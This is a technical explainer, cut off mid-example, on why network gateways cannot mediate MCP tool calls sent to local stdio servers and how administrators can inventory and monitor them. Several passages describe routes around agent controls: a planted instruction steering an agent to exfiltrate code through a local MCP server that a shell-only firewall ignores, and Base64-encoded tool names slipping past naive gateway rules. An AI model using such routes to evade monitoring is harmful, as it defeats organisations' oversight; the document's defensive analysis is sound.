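# Why network gateways cannot see local (stdio) tool servers, and how to route those servers through a mediation point

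## Local tool servers, gateways and complete mediation

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications discover and call tools offered by separate programs. Anthropic released it in late 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software libraries nearly half a billion times a month, according to the project's announcement of the current specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

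Tool servers are the programs that offer tools to AI applications. Some are network services, often run by another company. Others run on the same machine as the AI application, which starts them itself and exchanges messages with them over operating-system pipes. Organisations that want to control what their AI applications do commonly put a network gateway between the applications and the servers. The gateway is a proxy that logs tool calls sent over the network and can refuse them. Calls to a local server over a pipe don't pass through the gateway, so it can't log or block them, however it is configured.

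### Tools, clients and servers

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, the application around it supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model can then output a tool call, which is a request to run one of those tools with particular arguments. The application has the tool run and returns the result to the model. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and use them without a person choosing them. The page recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call.

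The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) page describes how MCP divides the work between three parties. The AI application (called the "host" in the specification) runs the conversation with the model, controls which connections exist and handles the user's consent. A client inside the application connects to exactly one tool server and sends it requests, so an application with five servers runs five clients. The server holds the tools and should not have access to the whole conversation or the other servers.

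The word "server" is slightly misleading here because it suggests a machine somewhere else. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, relays a warning that people who confuse local executables with remote MCP servers misjudge what those programs can reach. A local tool server is an ordinary program that, unless confined, runs with the rights of the person who started the application and can read that person's files.

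The client and server exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a small convention for calling procedures in another program using JSON text. A request carries an identifier, a method name and parameters, and the response repeats the identifier so that the client can match the two. A notification gets no response. The two methods that matter most for controlling tools are `tools/list`, which the client uses to get the server's list of tools, and `tools/call`, which it uses to have the server run one. Since the July 2026 revision, every request is self-contained and carries its own protocol version and client capabilities. Earlier revisions opened each connection with a handshake, according to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), and many older servers presumably still require one.

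### The two standard transports

In the stdio transport, the client starts the server as a child process and exchanges messages with it over the server's standard input and output, the text channels that the operating system gives every program. Each message is one line of JSON. Everything about a request, including the tool's name, is in that line, and the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) page notes that "there is no header layer".

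In Streamable HTTP, the server is a network service with a single address, and the client sends each message to it as an HTTP POST. The client also copies the method and tool name into the HTTP headers `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` so that intermediaries can route and inspect requests without parsing the body (Model Context Protocol, *Overview*, 2026).

A `tools/call` means the same thing over HTTP and stdio, and neither the model nor the user needs to notice which transport carries it. The transport matters to anyone who wants to mediate between client and server. The July 2026 revision made mediation easier on HTTP but did not change it on stdio.

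Stdio is also unlikely to disappear soon. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which hosts the protocol, describes MCP's original setting as a single AI application communicating with a local server process over stdio. An earlier draft of the MCP transport page recommended that clients support stdio whenever possible, and the current specification keeps it as one of the two standard transports.

### An issue-tracker server as the example

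Take a coding assistant on a developer's laptop, and a local server that connects it to the company's issue tracker. The server offers a tool, `create_issue`, which files a new issue. To make the assistant use it, the developer adds a few lines to the assistant's configuration file:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "issues": {
      "command": "node",
      "args": ["/opt/issue-server/index.js"],
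      "env": { "TRACKER_TOKEN": "example-token-123" }
    }
  }
}
```

The key names differ somewhat between applications, but the content is much the same. The client starts the server by running `command` with the arguments in `args`. `env` sets environment variables for the new process, one of which holds the access token that the server presents to the issue tracker. This follows the protocol's March 2025 authorization rules, a copy of which is in the code repository *Model Context Protocol in OCaml*. Under those rules, stdio servers should take their credentials from the environment, and the protocol's own authorization scheme is for HTTP.

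There is no network address anywhere in the entry. When the model decides to file an issue, the client sends the server a message like this one (with line breaks added and the version metadata left out):

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "create_issue",
            "arguments": {"project": "web",
                          "title": "Login page times out"}}}
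```

The server reads it and uses its token to create the issue in the tracker. Starting the server by its original command, with nothing in between, is a direct launch.

### What a network gateway is for

People buy or build gateways to do several jobs at once. Zuplo, which sells a gateway, lists five of these jobs in its *MCP Gateway overview*, and the list is a fair description of the product category.

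A gateway keeps an inventory of approved servers that developers and their applications can look up. For authentication, the user signs in once through the company's identity provider, and the gateway obtains or holds the separate credential that each server behind it requires. The token in the example's configuration file would then not need to be on the laptop. An administrator can also set permissions for each tool, such as by publishing a version of the issue-tracker server that offers reading and searching but leaves out `create_issue`. The gateway logs every tool call and can check the content that passes through, for instance to remove personal data or detect injected instructions.

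*MCP Gateway Comparison* (Doerrfeld, 2026), a post on Zuplo's blog, reports a survey by the company in which 70% of those who use MCP servers had between two and seven configured. Doerrfeld describes a company without a gateway, where every developer pastes long-lived tokens into local files and nobody can say which agents reach which systems. Both the survey and the description come from a vendor and call for some caution, but the description matches the configuration file above quite exactly.

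A gateway can enforce per-tool permissions using the `Mcp-Name` header alone, but to check content it must read the arguments in the body. A gateway that reads only headers relies on the server to detect when the header and body name different tools. The specification defines an error code for this mismatch.

### Which servers the gateways cover

Zuplo describes its gateway as fronting "remote" MCP servers. Doerrfeld compares ten gateways, including Zuplo's, and reports that most govern remote servers over Streamable HTTP, so a local stdio server typically needs to be converted to an HTTP service or put in a container before a gateway can front it. Only one of the ten, Usercentrics MCP Manager, is listed as "local/remote" in the comparison's deployment column. Doerrfeld doesn't specify how many gateways "most" covers, and a short table cell is weak evidence of what a product does, so a buyer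 would have to read each maker's documentation.

The limit is more basic than product scope. *Proxy Modes for Agent-Tool Protocols*, an Internet-Draft by an independent author (Gaikwad, 2026), sorts MCP intermediaries by where they sit and how much of the traffic they interpret. The type an administrator would most like to have diverts traffic at the network layer without changing the client or server. Gaikwad restricts this type to HTTP and says that transports such as stdio "have no network path to intercept". The draft is one person's work in progress, and the standards body that publishes it has not endorsed it, but this point is a fact about operating systems.

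A gateway's log therefore can't show which calls bypassed the gateway. Zuplo writes that every internal MCP call from every one of its employees goes through one gateway. That may be true, but the gateway's log can't confirm it, because a call made over a pipe leaves no entry there. Confirming it requires checking the company's laptops.

### The reference monitor and complete mediation

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described a mechanism called the reference monitor. It sits between the active parties in a system (users and the programs that act for them) and the resources they use, and it allows or denies each access. In a tool call, the active party is the coding assistant, the access is the `tools/call` message, and the resource is `create_issue` with the tracker behind it.

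Anderson asked three things of such a mechanism:

- The system must invoke it on every access.
- It must resist tampering, since a program that can rewrite the check has no need to pass it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly, because otherwise nobody knows whether it works.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses the term complete mediation for the principle that a system must check every access to every object for authority. If a gateway checks nineteen calls out of twenty, its log is still fairly useful for statistics, but its prohibitions hold only for callers that happen to take the checked path. A developer in a hurry may bypass the gateway without bad intent, and so may a model that is following instructions somebody planted in a document.

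The first requirement that a pipe-connected server breaks is invocation. Suppose the company's gateway offers the issue tracker without `create_issue`, because the company does not want assistants to file issues. The developer's laptop still has the configuration entry from above, so the assistant starts the local server, calls `create_issue` and files the issue. The gateway cannot block this call because it never receives it, even if nobody has tampered with the gateway and its code is flawless.

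Closing this gap requires a mediation point, meaning any place on the network or the machine that checks each tool call against policy before the server carries it out. For a stdio server, it can be a relay that the client starts in the server's place, a bridge that offers the server over HTTP, or a gateway that runs the server in a container. Resistance to tampering then becomes the harder problem. In each case, the server can still be launched directly until somebody blocks that route, and on a laptop the person who can edit the configuration file is often the person whose calls the policy covers. A commercial gateway with a sign-in service, a token store and an analytics pipeline is also too large to meet Anderson's smallness requirement, whatever the transport.

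The AI application can still check a call sent over a pipe, because it sees every call that its own clients send. Gaire and co-authors treat the application as the place where MCP enforces policy. It holds each request and asks the user or consults a rule before passing it on. They also report that current research regards this human approval as the primary, and often the only, line of defence. For an organisation, this is a weak substitute for a gateway, because each application has its own settings and its own log, if it keeps one, and the person who approves a call is the same developer who wanted it made.

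### Observing a call and refusing it

Gateways usually both log and block calls, but the two functions have different requirements. A program can log a call from a copy of the message, even if the copy arrives late. To block a call, the program must intercept the message before it reaches the server, and the server must have no other way to receive it.

In Gaikwad's draft, the policy layer is a chain of checks, each of which may pass, change or reject a message and leaves an audit record. Checks can run at four points: on the client's raw request, after the server is chosen but before forwarding, on the server's response before the client receives it, and after delivery. Only checks at the first two points can prevent `create_issue` from taking effect. A check on the response can still keep the result from the model, which is valuable when the tool reads confidential data, but it runs too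 late to stop a tool that writes, because the issue is already in the tracker. A check after delivery can only record what happened.

A record can still reveal an unknown server or help reconstruct what an assistant did, with little risk of breaking a developer's work. Software that monitors processes on the machine may be able to provide such a record for local servers without changing their configuration. But if a policy forbids assistants from filing issues, a log of `create_issue` calls only shows how often they violated it and does not prevent the calls.

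## Why a tool call over a pipe never reaches the network

The assistant's configuration entry for the issue tracker contains a command and no network address. To use the tracker, the client has to run that command as a process and open a channel to it. Both the process and the channel exist only inside the laptop. The steps below describe Linux and macOS; Windows does the same job with different system calls.

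### Starting the server

The client first calls the kernel, the core of the operating system, to create pipes. A pipe is a buffer in the kernel's memory with two ends, and bytes that a process writes into one end come out of the other in the same order. The kernel returns a file descriptor for each end, a small number that a process uses to refer to an open file or channel. Bytes in a pipe travel only one way, so the client needs one pipe for requests and another for replies. It usually creates a third for the server's error output.

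Next, the client creates a child process, which starts with copies of those descriptors. The launch code assigns the reading end of the request pipe to the child's descriptor 0 (standard input) and the writing end of the reply pipe to descriptor 1 (standard output). The child then loads `node` with the path from `args` and an environment that includes `TRACKER_TOKEN`.

The server's channel to the client already exists when the server's own code starts to run. The server reads its standard input, much as a command-line program reads what a person types. It doesn't open a connection to the client or listen for one.

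Many desktop AI applications run on Node.js, which on Linux and macOS connects to stdio tool servers through pairs of Unix-domain sockets instead of true pipes. A Unix-domain socket is a channel between processes on one machine, and the ones used here have no file name, port or network address. Someone searching the laptop for pipes may miss them, but a device on the network can't observe traffic through either kind of channel.

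### One line out, one line back

`create_issue` is rarely the first message. A client that also supports older servers should begin with `server/discover`, which asks the server for its protocol versions and capabilities, and fall back to the old handshake if the server doesn't recognise it. The client also needs the tool list from `tools/list`. Then the model outputs its tool call, the developer approves it, and the client writes this to the request pipe (the line breaks are for the page; the client sends a single line):

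```json
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":7,"method":"tools/call",
"params":{"name":"create_issue",
"arguments":{"project":"web","title":"Login page times out"},
"_meta":{"io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion":"2026-07-28",
"io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":{"name":"coding-assistant","version":"1.0.0"},
"io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities":{}}}}
```

Without the line breaks, the message is 336 bytes of text. The client adds a one-byte newline to mark the end. Under the Model Context Protocol, the server must reject a request whose `_meta` object lacks the protocol version or the client's capabilities. The client's name and version are optional.

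The kernel copies the 337 bytes from the client's memory into the pipe's buffer, which holds 64 KiB by default on Linux, and from there into the server's memory. The server collects bytes until it reaches the newline, parses the JSON and finds the tool name. It files the issue with the tracker's vendor over HTTPS, then writes its own line to standard output:

```json
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":7,"result":{"resultType":"complete",
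"content":[{"type":"text","text":"Created issue WEB-482"}],
"isError":false}}
```

The client matches the reply to the request by the number 7 and passes the text to the model. The exchange between client and server never leaves the laptop.

Standard output is reserved for protocol messages, so a leftover debugging `print` can corrupt the exchange. Servers write their logs to standard error instead, and the client may capture, forward or ignore that stream (Model Context Protocol). The July 2026 revision deprecates the protocol's own logging feature and suggests standard error as one replacement (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). If the client discards that stream, a local server can log every call and still leave no record.

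### What network controls need and a pipe lacks

The usual network controls all depend on something that this exchange never produced.

- Firewalls match packets by address, port and protocol. The kernel copied the line from one process to another without building a packet, so even a firewall on the laptop itself has nothing to match.
- A forward proxy relays the connections that programs open to other machines. The client opened none.
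- A reverse proxy takes over a server's published address and receives requests on its behalf. A stdio server has no address to take over.
- TLS inspection works on encrypted sessions (TLS is the encryption layer of HTTPS). The inspecting proxy ends the session with a certificate that the laptop trusts, reads the content and opens a second session to the destination. A pipe has no TLS handshake in which the proxy could present that certificate.
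- Proxy environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` are a convention among HTTP libraries, which read them before opening a connection and then connect to the proxy instead. Code that writes to a pipe doesn't consult them.

Adding `HTTPS_PROXY` to the `env` block does not make tool calls visible to a gateway, though an administrator might assume it does. The variable may send the server's requests to the tracker through a proxy, but the server makes those requests after it has received the tool call. Even this works only if the server's HTTP library reads the variable, which Node.js has long ignored by default.

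The message sits in the pipe as plain text, so encryption is not the obstacle. Software with enough rights on the laptop can read it there, but this requires monitoring the machine instead of the network.

If the issue-tracker server instead used HTTP and listened at 127.0.0.1, the address a machine uses to reach itself, the client's request would pass through the kernel's networking code as packets. A firewall on the laptop could match those packets, but they wouldn't leave the laptop, so a gateway elsewhere in the company would still not receive them. Switching a server to HTTP therefore puts it behind a gateway only if somebody also points the client at the gateway's address.

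The pipe and the message format cause separate problems. The same newline-delimited messages also work over a TCP connection, which the Model Context Protocol allows as a custom transport. A firewall would then have an address and port to match, but a gateway would still have to parse each line to learn which tool the client called, because the format has no headers.

### The same call over Streamable HTTP

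Suppose the company runs the issue-tracker server as a network service. The protocol's official site gives 2026-07-28 as the current version (Model Context Protocol), and under that revision the client would send:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: issues.example.com
Mcp-Name: create_issue
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Authorization: Bearer example-access-token
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Content-Type: application/json
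Accept: application/json, text/event-stream

(the same JSON object as on the pipe)
```

The JSON is the same over a pipe as over HTTP, but HTTP adds a destination address and headers. TLS normally encrypts the whole request in transit, but if the client's TLS session ends at the gateway, the gateway can read all of it.

#### Tool name and arguments

The tool name appears twice here, in the body and in `Mcp-Name`. Before this revision it appeared only in the body, so a gateway had to parse the JSON to distinguish a tool call from a request for the tool list, as Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* explains. Gateways could therefore already control HTTP calls, and the new headers reduce the processing required.

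Arguments can appear in headers too. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) page lets a server's author mark parameters in a tool's schema to be copied into headers. If the author marks `project`, the client must add a header such as `Mcp-Param-Project: web`, and a gateway can allow issues in `web` and refuse them in `payroll` without reading the body. This works for text, whole numbers and true/false values. A draft of the tool rules warns authors not to mark passwords or personal data, because intermediaries on the network can read the headers (Model Context Protocol). Clients on stdio may ignore the markings.

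A gateway rule that compares the raw text of the `Mcp-Name` header with a list of forbidden tool names could miss a forbidden call if the name is encoded. Header values allow only a limited set of characters, so a client must encode a tool name that contains any others in Base64, a way of writing arbitrary bytes in plain letters and digits, between the markers `=?base64?` and `?=`. The server must decode the value before comparing it with the body. A client could presumably encode an ordinary name as well and send `=?base64?Y3JlYXRlX2lzc3Vl?=`, which decodes to `create_issue` and so matches the body, but the raw text would not match `create_issue` on the gateway's list. The specification requires intermediaries that inspect these values to decode them, so the fault would lie with the gateway.

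#### Identity

Over HTTP, the `Authorization` header can hold an access token, which the client must send with every request if the server uses the protocol's authorization scheme. A gateway that issued the token, or can look it up, can identify the caller. The Agentic AI Foundation says a main benefit of the revision is that each request carries its operation and the caller's identity, so any proxy or policy engine can act on it without storing earlier requests.

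Stdio has no such header, and the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) page retains the older rule that credentials come from the environment. In the example, `TRACKER_TOKEN` entered the server's environment when the client launched it, and it never crosses the pipe. `TRACKER_TOKEN` identifies the server to the issue tracker, whereas the token in the HTTP request identifies the client to the server. A stdio server doesn't verify its client. It accepts whatever arrives on its standard input, on the assumption that its parent process wrote it.

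The message on the pipe names `coding-assistant` in its `clientInfo` field, and the HTTP body contains the same field. The sender fills it in and nobody verifies it. The specification intends the field for display, logging and debugging and advises against using it for security decisions (Model Context Protocol). A complete recording of the pipe would therefore show the tool call and which application claimed to make it. To identify the person behind the call, an investigator would have to check which operating system user account owned the process.

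#### Sessions

In earlier revisions, an HTTP server could assign a session ID that the client repeated in an `Mcp-Session-Id` header, and a gateway could use that ID to group related calls. The July 2026 revision removed the header, so a gateway that relied on it needs another way to group calls. One candidate is `traceparent`, an optional field in `_meta` that distributed tracing systems use to link the steps of one operation.

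Under the specification, a client cannot treat a running stdio server as a session, with one process per conversation. A client may mix unrelated requests in one process, and it should not start and stop the process along with a conversation. Consecutive calls may therefore come from different conversations, and nothing in the required fields distinguishes them.

### Why local servers still use stdio

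The Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends stdio for servers that people run on their own machines, to "limit access to just the MCP client" and keep out other software. A server that listens on a local port instead accepts connections from any program on the machine unless it requires a credential, and even a web page can sometimes reach it.

In the web-page attack, called DNS rebinding, a developer opens a page at attacker.example. Browsers let a page's scripts exchange data freely with the host and port that the page came from. The attacker then changes the DNS record that translates attacker.example into an address, so that the name points to 127.0.0.1. The script's next request goes to the developer's own laptop, but the browser still treats it as a request to the page's own site. If an unprotected issue-tracker server is listening on that port, the page can call `create_issue`,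 and the server will file the issue with the developer's token.

To prevent this, an HTTP server must check the `Origin` header, in which the browser names the site a request comes from, and return status 403 if it is invalid. The specification also recommends that a local server listen only on 127.0.0.1 and authenticate every connection (Model Context Protocol). A server that communicates only over stdio needs none of these measures, because it has no port for a browser to connect to.

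People do forget such measures. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find MCP servers and confirmed that 7,973 were live by sending each one a handshake. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools with no authentication. Most of the open servers sampled appeared to be tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database, and anybody who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers. The study covers only servers that a search engine could find, so the percentage doesn't apply to servers inside company networks. Still, nobody can expose a stdio server this way by forgetting a setting.

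Some vendors choose stdio for this reason. HashiCorp's MCP server for Vault, its product for storing passwords and keys, uses stdio by default. HashiCorp's *MCP server best practices* recommends running the server locally to limit the Vault environment's public exposure, and adding further application and network controls if the server is hosted remotely.

Stdio doesn't protect the user from the server, so it won't keep a hostile issue-tracker server away from the developer's files. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that the stdio transport in the protocol's software libraries "is not a sandbox". Under the policy, those libraries don't defend either side of a pipe against the other, because a malicious server is already running code on the machine and a malicious client already controls the process it started.

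Because the issue-tracker server has no network address, neither a stranger's web page nor the company's gateway can reach it. Moving the server to HTTP lets the gateway connect, but other software may then be able to connect too, so somebody has to add the origin checks and authentication that stdio made unnecessary.

### What the network does show

The issue-tracker server can't file an issue without contacting the tracker's vendor, and it does so with an ordinary HTTPS request that crosses the company's network like any other. An administrator can usually learn the vendor's host name, the time and the amount of data from it. With TLS inspection, the administrator can also read the path, the token and the title of the new issue. (Some programs keep their own list of trusted certificate authorities, so behind an inspecting proxy the request may simply fail until somebody adds the company's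 certificate.)

This information may be enough to detect that laptops are contacting a vendor nobody approved, but it is a poor basis for controlling tool calls.

The request carries a token from the configuration file that belongs to the developer, or perhaps to a whole team, so it doesn't identify the agent. If the developer also has a script that files issues with the same token, the script's requests may look identical to the agent's, and the vendor's audit log will attribute both to the same account.

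It also lacks the MCP tool name. The administrator sees a call to the vendor's API, but would have to read the server's code to know which tools make which calls. One tool may make several requests. Several tools may also use the same path, which is common when the vendor's API uses GraphQL, a query language in which reads and writes typically go to one address. To block `create_issue` but allow searches, the gateway would then have to parse the vendor's query format, and the administrator would need a different rule for every vendor.

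Tool calls that the developer refused are missing as well. Suppose the assistant proposed `delete_issue`, the developer declined, and the assistant filed a new issue instead. The vendor and the network receive only the second action. The proposed deletion would probably be more interesting to someone investigating whether a planted instruction had misled the assistant.

If a stdio server exits unexpectedly, the client should restart it and may send the lost request again. If the server had already filed the issue but crashed before replying, the resent request will make it file the issue twice. On the network, this looks the same as an assistant deciding to file two issues.

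A server that only reads local files gives a network observer even less to see. When the client calls a tool such as `read_file`, it writes a line to the pipe, and the server opens the file through the kernel and writes the contents back, all without using the network. The table compares what a network observer can learn from each server.

| | Issue-tracker server, `create_issue` | File server, `read_file` |
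|---|---|---|
| Tool call from client to server | Nothing | Nothing |
| Traffic that the server itself sends | HTTPS request to the vendor | None |
| Readable without TLS inspection | Usually the host name; time and amount of data | Nothing |
| Readable with TLS inspection | Path, token and issue title | Nothing |
| Still missing | Agent, MCP tool name, refused calls | Any sign that a call took place |

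The AI application's own traffic may reveal more. If an outside provider hosts the model, the application sends the provider the tool descriptions, receives the model's proposed call, and later returns the result, all over HTTPS. A proxy that decrypts this connection can see the `create_issue` call, in the provider's own format, and the contents of a local file after `read_file` has returned them. It may also see a proposed call that the developer refused.

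This is useful for logging but weaker for enforcing policy, because the proxy reads the model's proposed tool calls, and the application determines afterwards what to send down the pipe. An application can also call a tool without querying the model, and a model running on the laptop produces no such traffic.

### A firewall attached to another process

The vendor request in the example can at least be inspected, but in some systems a filter misses that too. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, a coding assistant that works on a repository in a temporary environment on GitHub's infrastructure, has a firewall that limits its internet access. The firewall is on by default and allows connections to a list of approved hosts, including common package registries. It is meant to reduce the risk that unexpected behaviour or malicious instructions lead the agent to leak code.

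According to GitHub's documentation, the firewall applies only to processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, which runs shell commands. It does not apply to MCP servers or to processes from the setup steps that a repository's owner configures. The wording was the same in August 2026 as in April, when the product was still called Copilot coding agent. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall and that customers should not treat it as a comprehensive solution.

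Suppose a planted instruction tells the agent to send source code to attacker.example. If the agent tries to send it from its shell with `curl`, a command-line program for web requests, the firewall blocks the connection and GitHub adds a warning to the pull request, giving the address and the command. If the agent instead passes the code to a tool on a local MCP server, and that server sends it to the same address, the firewall does not apply. Presumably no warning appears either, since the warning reports blocked requests.

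According to the documentation's list of limitations, the firewall does not govern MCP servers in general. The default list of approved hosts could suggest otherwise, because it includes the hosts from which the Playwright MCP server, a tool server for controlling a web browser, downloads its browsers.

A firewall could block the server's connection to attacker.example because that connection, unlike a tool call over a pipe, is network traffic. GitHub's firewall doesn't block it because it covers only processes started through the Bash tool, and the MCP server isn't one of them. An administrator who relies on any outgoing filter therefore needs to know which processes it covers.

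Extending the filter to the tool server would close the second gap but not the first. Even a filter that covered every process on the machine could not distinguish `create_issue` from a harmless search by destination, because both go to the same vendor. A check on the pipe could refuse `create_issue`, but it would not control where the server sends data while carrying out a permitted call. An organisation that worries about both has to check the calls on the machine and also limit the server's outgoing traffic, for instance by running it in a container.

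## Finding local servers and observing their calls on the machine

To check tool calls on the machine, an administrator first has to know which local servers run there and which applications start them. Published figures give only a rough idea of how many local servers to expect.

### How common stdio servers are

No measurement from 2025 or 2026 with a clearly stated method seems to give the share of running tool servers that use stdio. The nearest, *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025), counts clients rather than servers. It draws on a two-week crawl of six online catalogues of MCP software, with placeholders and inactive copies removed. Of the 341 remaining clients, 339 supported stdio and 95 supported Streamable HTTP as of August 2025.

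Nearly every client could therefore start a local server, but the count doesn't measure how many people had one running. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure for stdio, 130 clients or 38.1%. The shares there add up to about 100%, so the paper may be counting each client under a single main protocol. That is a guess, and the discrepancy is a reason to treat both numbers with care.

The most useful figures on the servers people run come from Pluto Security, which sells discovery and control of AI tools and collects data from its customers' machines. In its August 2026 figures, 57% of the machines with at least one MCP server ran a local process, and 86% connected to a remote server. Many did both, and 14.2% had only local servers. Of all server installations, 33% ran as a local process. The median machine had three distinct servers, and the median organisation had 288.

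Pluto describes its method only in outline, and its "local process" category includes more than stdio servers. One server it examined, `mcp-atlassian`, can also run on a laptop in HTTP mode, where it listened on every network interface without authentication. The distinction matters little for gateway coverage, because a gateway elsewhere in the company also misses that local HTTP traffic.

An older and much higher figure comes from NHIMG's page about its training course, which says that 86% of deployments run locally on developers' machines. The page also repeats some of the counts that NHIMG's *MCP server sprawl is exposing enterprise credentials at scale* relays from Clutch Security, another vendor. The gap between 86% and 33% could reflect a real move to remote servers, or just two vendors with different customers and definitions.

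Internet-wide scans of any size miss stdio servers, because a scanner finds a server by sending packets to an address and port, and a stdio server has neither. The 7,973 live servers that Zhou and colleagues confirmed were all network endpoints. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) counted 640 servers that answered over HTTP during four runs in July 2026, and explicitly excluded stdio servers.

Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* reports an analysis by Bloomberry in which 93% of MCP servers use Streamable HTTP and 7% use SSE, its deprecated predecessor. Those shares total 100% without stdio, so the analysis presumably covered only servers with a network address and does not show that stdio has fallen out of use.

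Catalogues list the stdio servers that people have published. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) gathered 67,057 servers from five registries in mid-2025. In four of those registries, more than 99% of the servers were public GitHub repositories. The other datasets that *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reviews also come from GitHub or registries. An entry may declare its transport, as in the City of San Francisco's registry, which lists a package of AWS servers as `stdio`. The entry doesn't show whether anyone has installed the package, so an organisation has to count its own servers.

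### Step 1: read the configuration files

The count starts with the files that tell each AI application which servers it may start, because these also list servers that aren't running at the moment. They exist at three levels:

| Level | Typical files | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| User | `~/.cursor/mcp.json` (Cursor), `~/.claude.json` (Claude Code) | Every project that this person opens |
| Project | `.mcp.json`, `.cursor/mcp.json` or `.vscode/mcp.json` in a code repository | Anyone who opens the project in a matching application |
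| Application | `claude_desktop_config.json` (Claude Desktop), extension folders | One application on one machine |

Vendors sometimes move these files, so the list needs checking against each application's current documentation. Windows also has its own registry of servers to search.

A script can walk through the home directories and repositories on each machine and parse every file it finds. Searching for `mcpServers` isn't enough, since VS Code uses the key `servers` and some applications use TOML instead of JSON.

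An entry with a `command` describes a local stdio server. An entry with a `url` describes a server that the client reaches over HTTP, which may still be local if the address is 127.0.0.1. For each local server, the script should save the file's path, the command, its arguments and the names of the environment variables. It should leave out the variables' values so that the inventory doesn't collect developers' secrets, such as each developer's `TRACKER_TOKEN`.

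Configuration files miss several kinds of server:

- An extension can bundle a server and register it with the application, so the server never appears in the file that the developer edits. The script has to search the extension folders as well.
- A developer's own agent may contain the launch command in its source code, or receive it as a command-line option.
- A project file arrives whenever somebody clones a repository, so yesterday's list may already be incomplete.

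The files also list servers people no longer use, because an entry stays there long after its owner has forgotten it. An entry such as `npx -y @example/notes-server` doesn't specify a version, so the file alone can't show which code ran.

### Step 2: list the child processes

Next, the administrator looks for processes that the AI applications have started. On Linux and macOS, this command lists every process with its own number, its parent's number, its user and its full command line:

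```
ps axwwo pid,ppid,user,command
```

On the developer's laptop from the example, with two more servers added, the relevant lines might look like this:

```
  PID  PPID USER  COMMAND
 4100     1 dana  /opt/coding-assistant/coding-assistant
 4172  4100 dana  node /opt/issue-server/index.js
 4180  4100 dana  npm exec @example/notes-server
 4194  4180 dana  node /home/dana/.npm/_npx/3f9c/node_modules/.bin/notes-server
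 4201  4100 dana  docker run --rm -i ghcr.io/safedep/vet:v1.12.16 ...
```

The assistant is process 4100, and the issue-tracker server, process 4172, is its direct child. The server's process name is only `node`, the same as other Node.js programs, but the script path in its arguments identifies it.

Process 4180 is a package runner, a program that downloads a package if necessary and then runs it. Padilla names `npx` for JavaScript and `pip` or `uvx` for Python as the main ways to distribute local servers. `npx` appears in the list as `npm exec`, and the server is the runner's child. A script has to check all of the assistant's descendant processes, because one that checks only direct children would record the runner and miss the server.

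A server started through Docker is harder to trace. *The State of MCP Registries* gives an example of a registry entry that resolves to the `docker run` command above. Process 4201 is only Docker's command-line tool. The server runs in a container under Docker's background service, so it isn't a descendant of the assistant's process, and on macOS it runs inside a virtual machine. The image name and version in the command line are the best clues to what the server is.

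Some of an assistant's child processes aren't tool servers. Coding assistants start shells, and editors start language servers, which check code for errors and often exchange JSON-RPC over standard input and output, as local MCP servers do. On Linux, `ls -l /proc/4172/fd` shows whether the standard input and output of process 4172 (descriptors 0 and 1) are connected to a pipe or socket. This check narrows the list but doesn't prove that a process is an MCP server.

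The listing is also a snapshot, so it misses applications that aren't open and servers that a client starts only when needed. A server may detach from its parent and show up as a child of process 1, and an editor connected to a remote machine may start its servers on that machine. Repeating the listing every few minutes helps somewhat. Security software that records every process start is better, because it logs even a server that runs for two seconds.

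### Step 3: compare the two lists

The administrator then matches the lists by command and arguments, not by the name in the configuration file (`issues` in the example), which is only a label the developer chose.

| In a configuration file | Among the processes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A local server in use |
| Yes | No | Application closed, server started on demand, or an abandoned entry |
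| No | Yes | Server from an extension or a developer's own agent, an entry deleted after launch, or not an MCP server |
| No | No | No server, or one that both methods missed |

A server found only in a file belongs in the inventory, since the client can start it at any moment. A person needs to look at any process without a file entry. Both methods can miss the kind of server in the last row, which an extension starts on demand for a few seconds.

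Pluto recommends recording each server's owner, version, startup command, transport, listening interfaces and clients. It also argues that an allowlist of server names alone is insufficient, because the security team needs to know which artifact ran, how it was launched and what it could access. In the example, replacing `/opt/issue-server/index.js` would change neither the configuration entry nor the process listing, but a hash of the file would reveal the replacement.

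### Recording calls in the kernel

An inventory shows which servers exist but not what the assistant asks them to do. On Linux, a monitoring program can read the calls as they pass through the kernel. *MCPSpy*, an open-source command-line tool by Alex Ilgayev, does this with eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel at chosen points. The kernel checks each program before loading it to make sure it can't crash or hang the system.

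When the assistant calls `create_issue`, the client writes the call as a line of JSON, and the kernel handles that write in a function named `vfs_write`. An eBPF program attached to that function checks whether the bytes look like JSON. Most writes on a laptop don't, and the program ignores them right away to keep overhead low. It copies the rest, along with the writing process's ID and name, into a buffer that the monitoring program reads.

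When the server picks up the line, a second eBPF program attached to `vfs_read` does the same for the reading process. The monitoring program then matches the write with the read, checks that the text is valid JSON-RPC and extracts the method and parameters. The result is one record with a sender and a receiver. In the documented format, with the example's values filled in, it would look like this:

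```json
{
  "timestamp": "2026-10-07T09:14:22.318Z",
  "transport_type": "stdio",
  "stdio_transport": {
    "from_pid": 4100,
    "from_comm": "coding-assistan",
    "to_pid": 4172,
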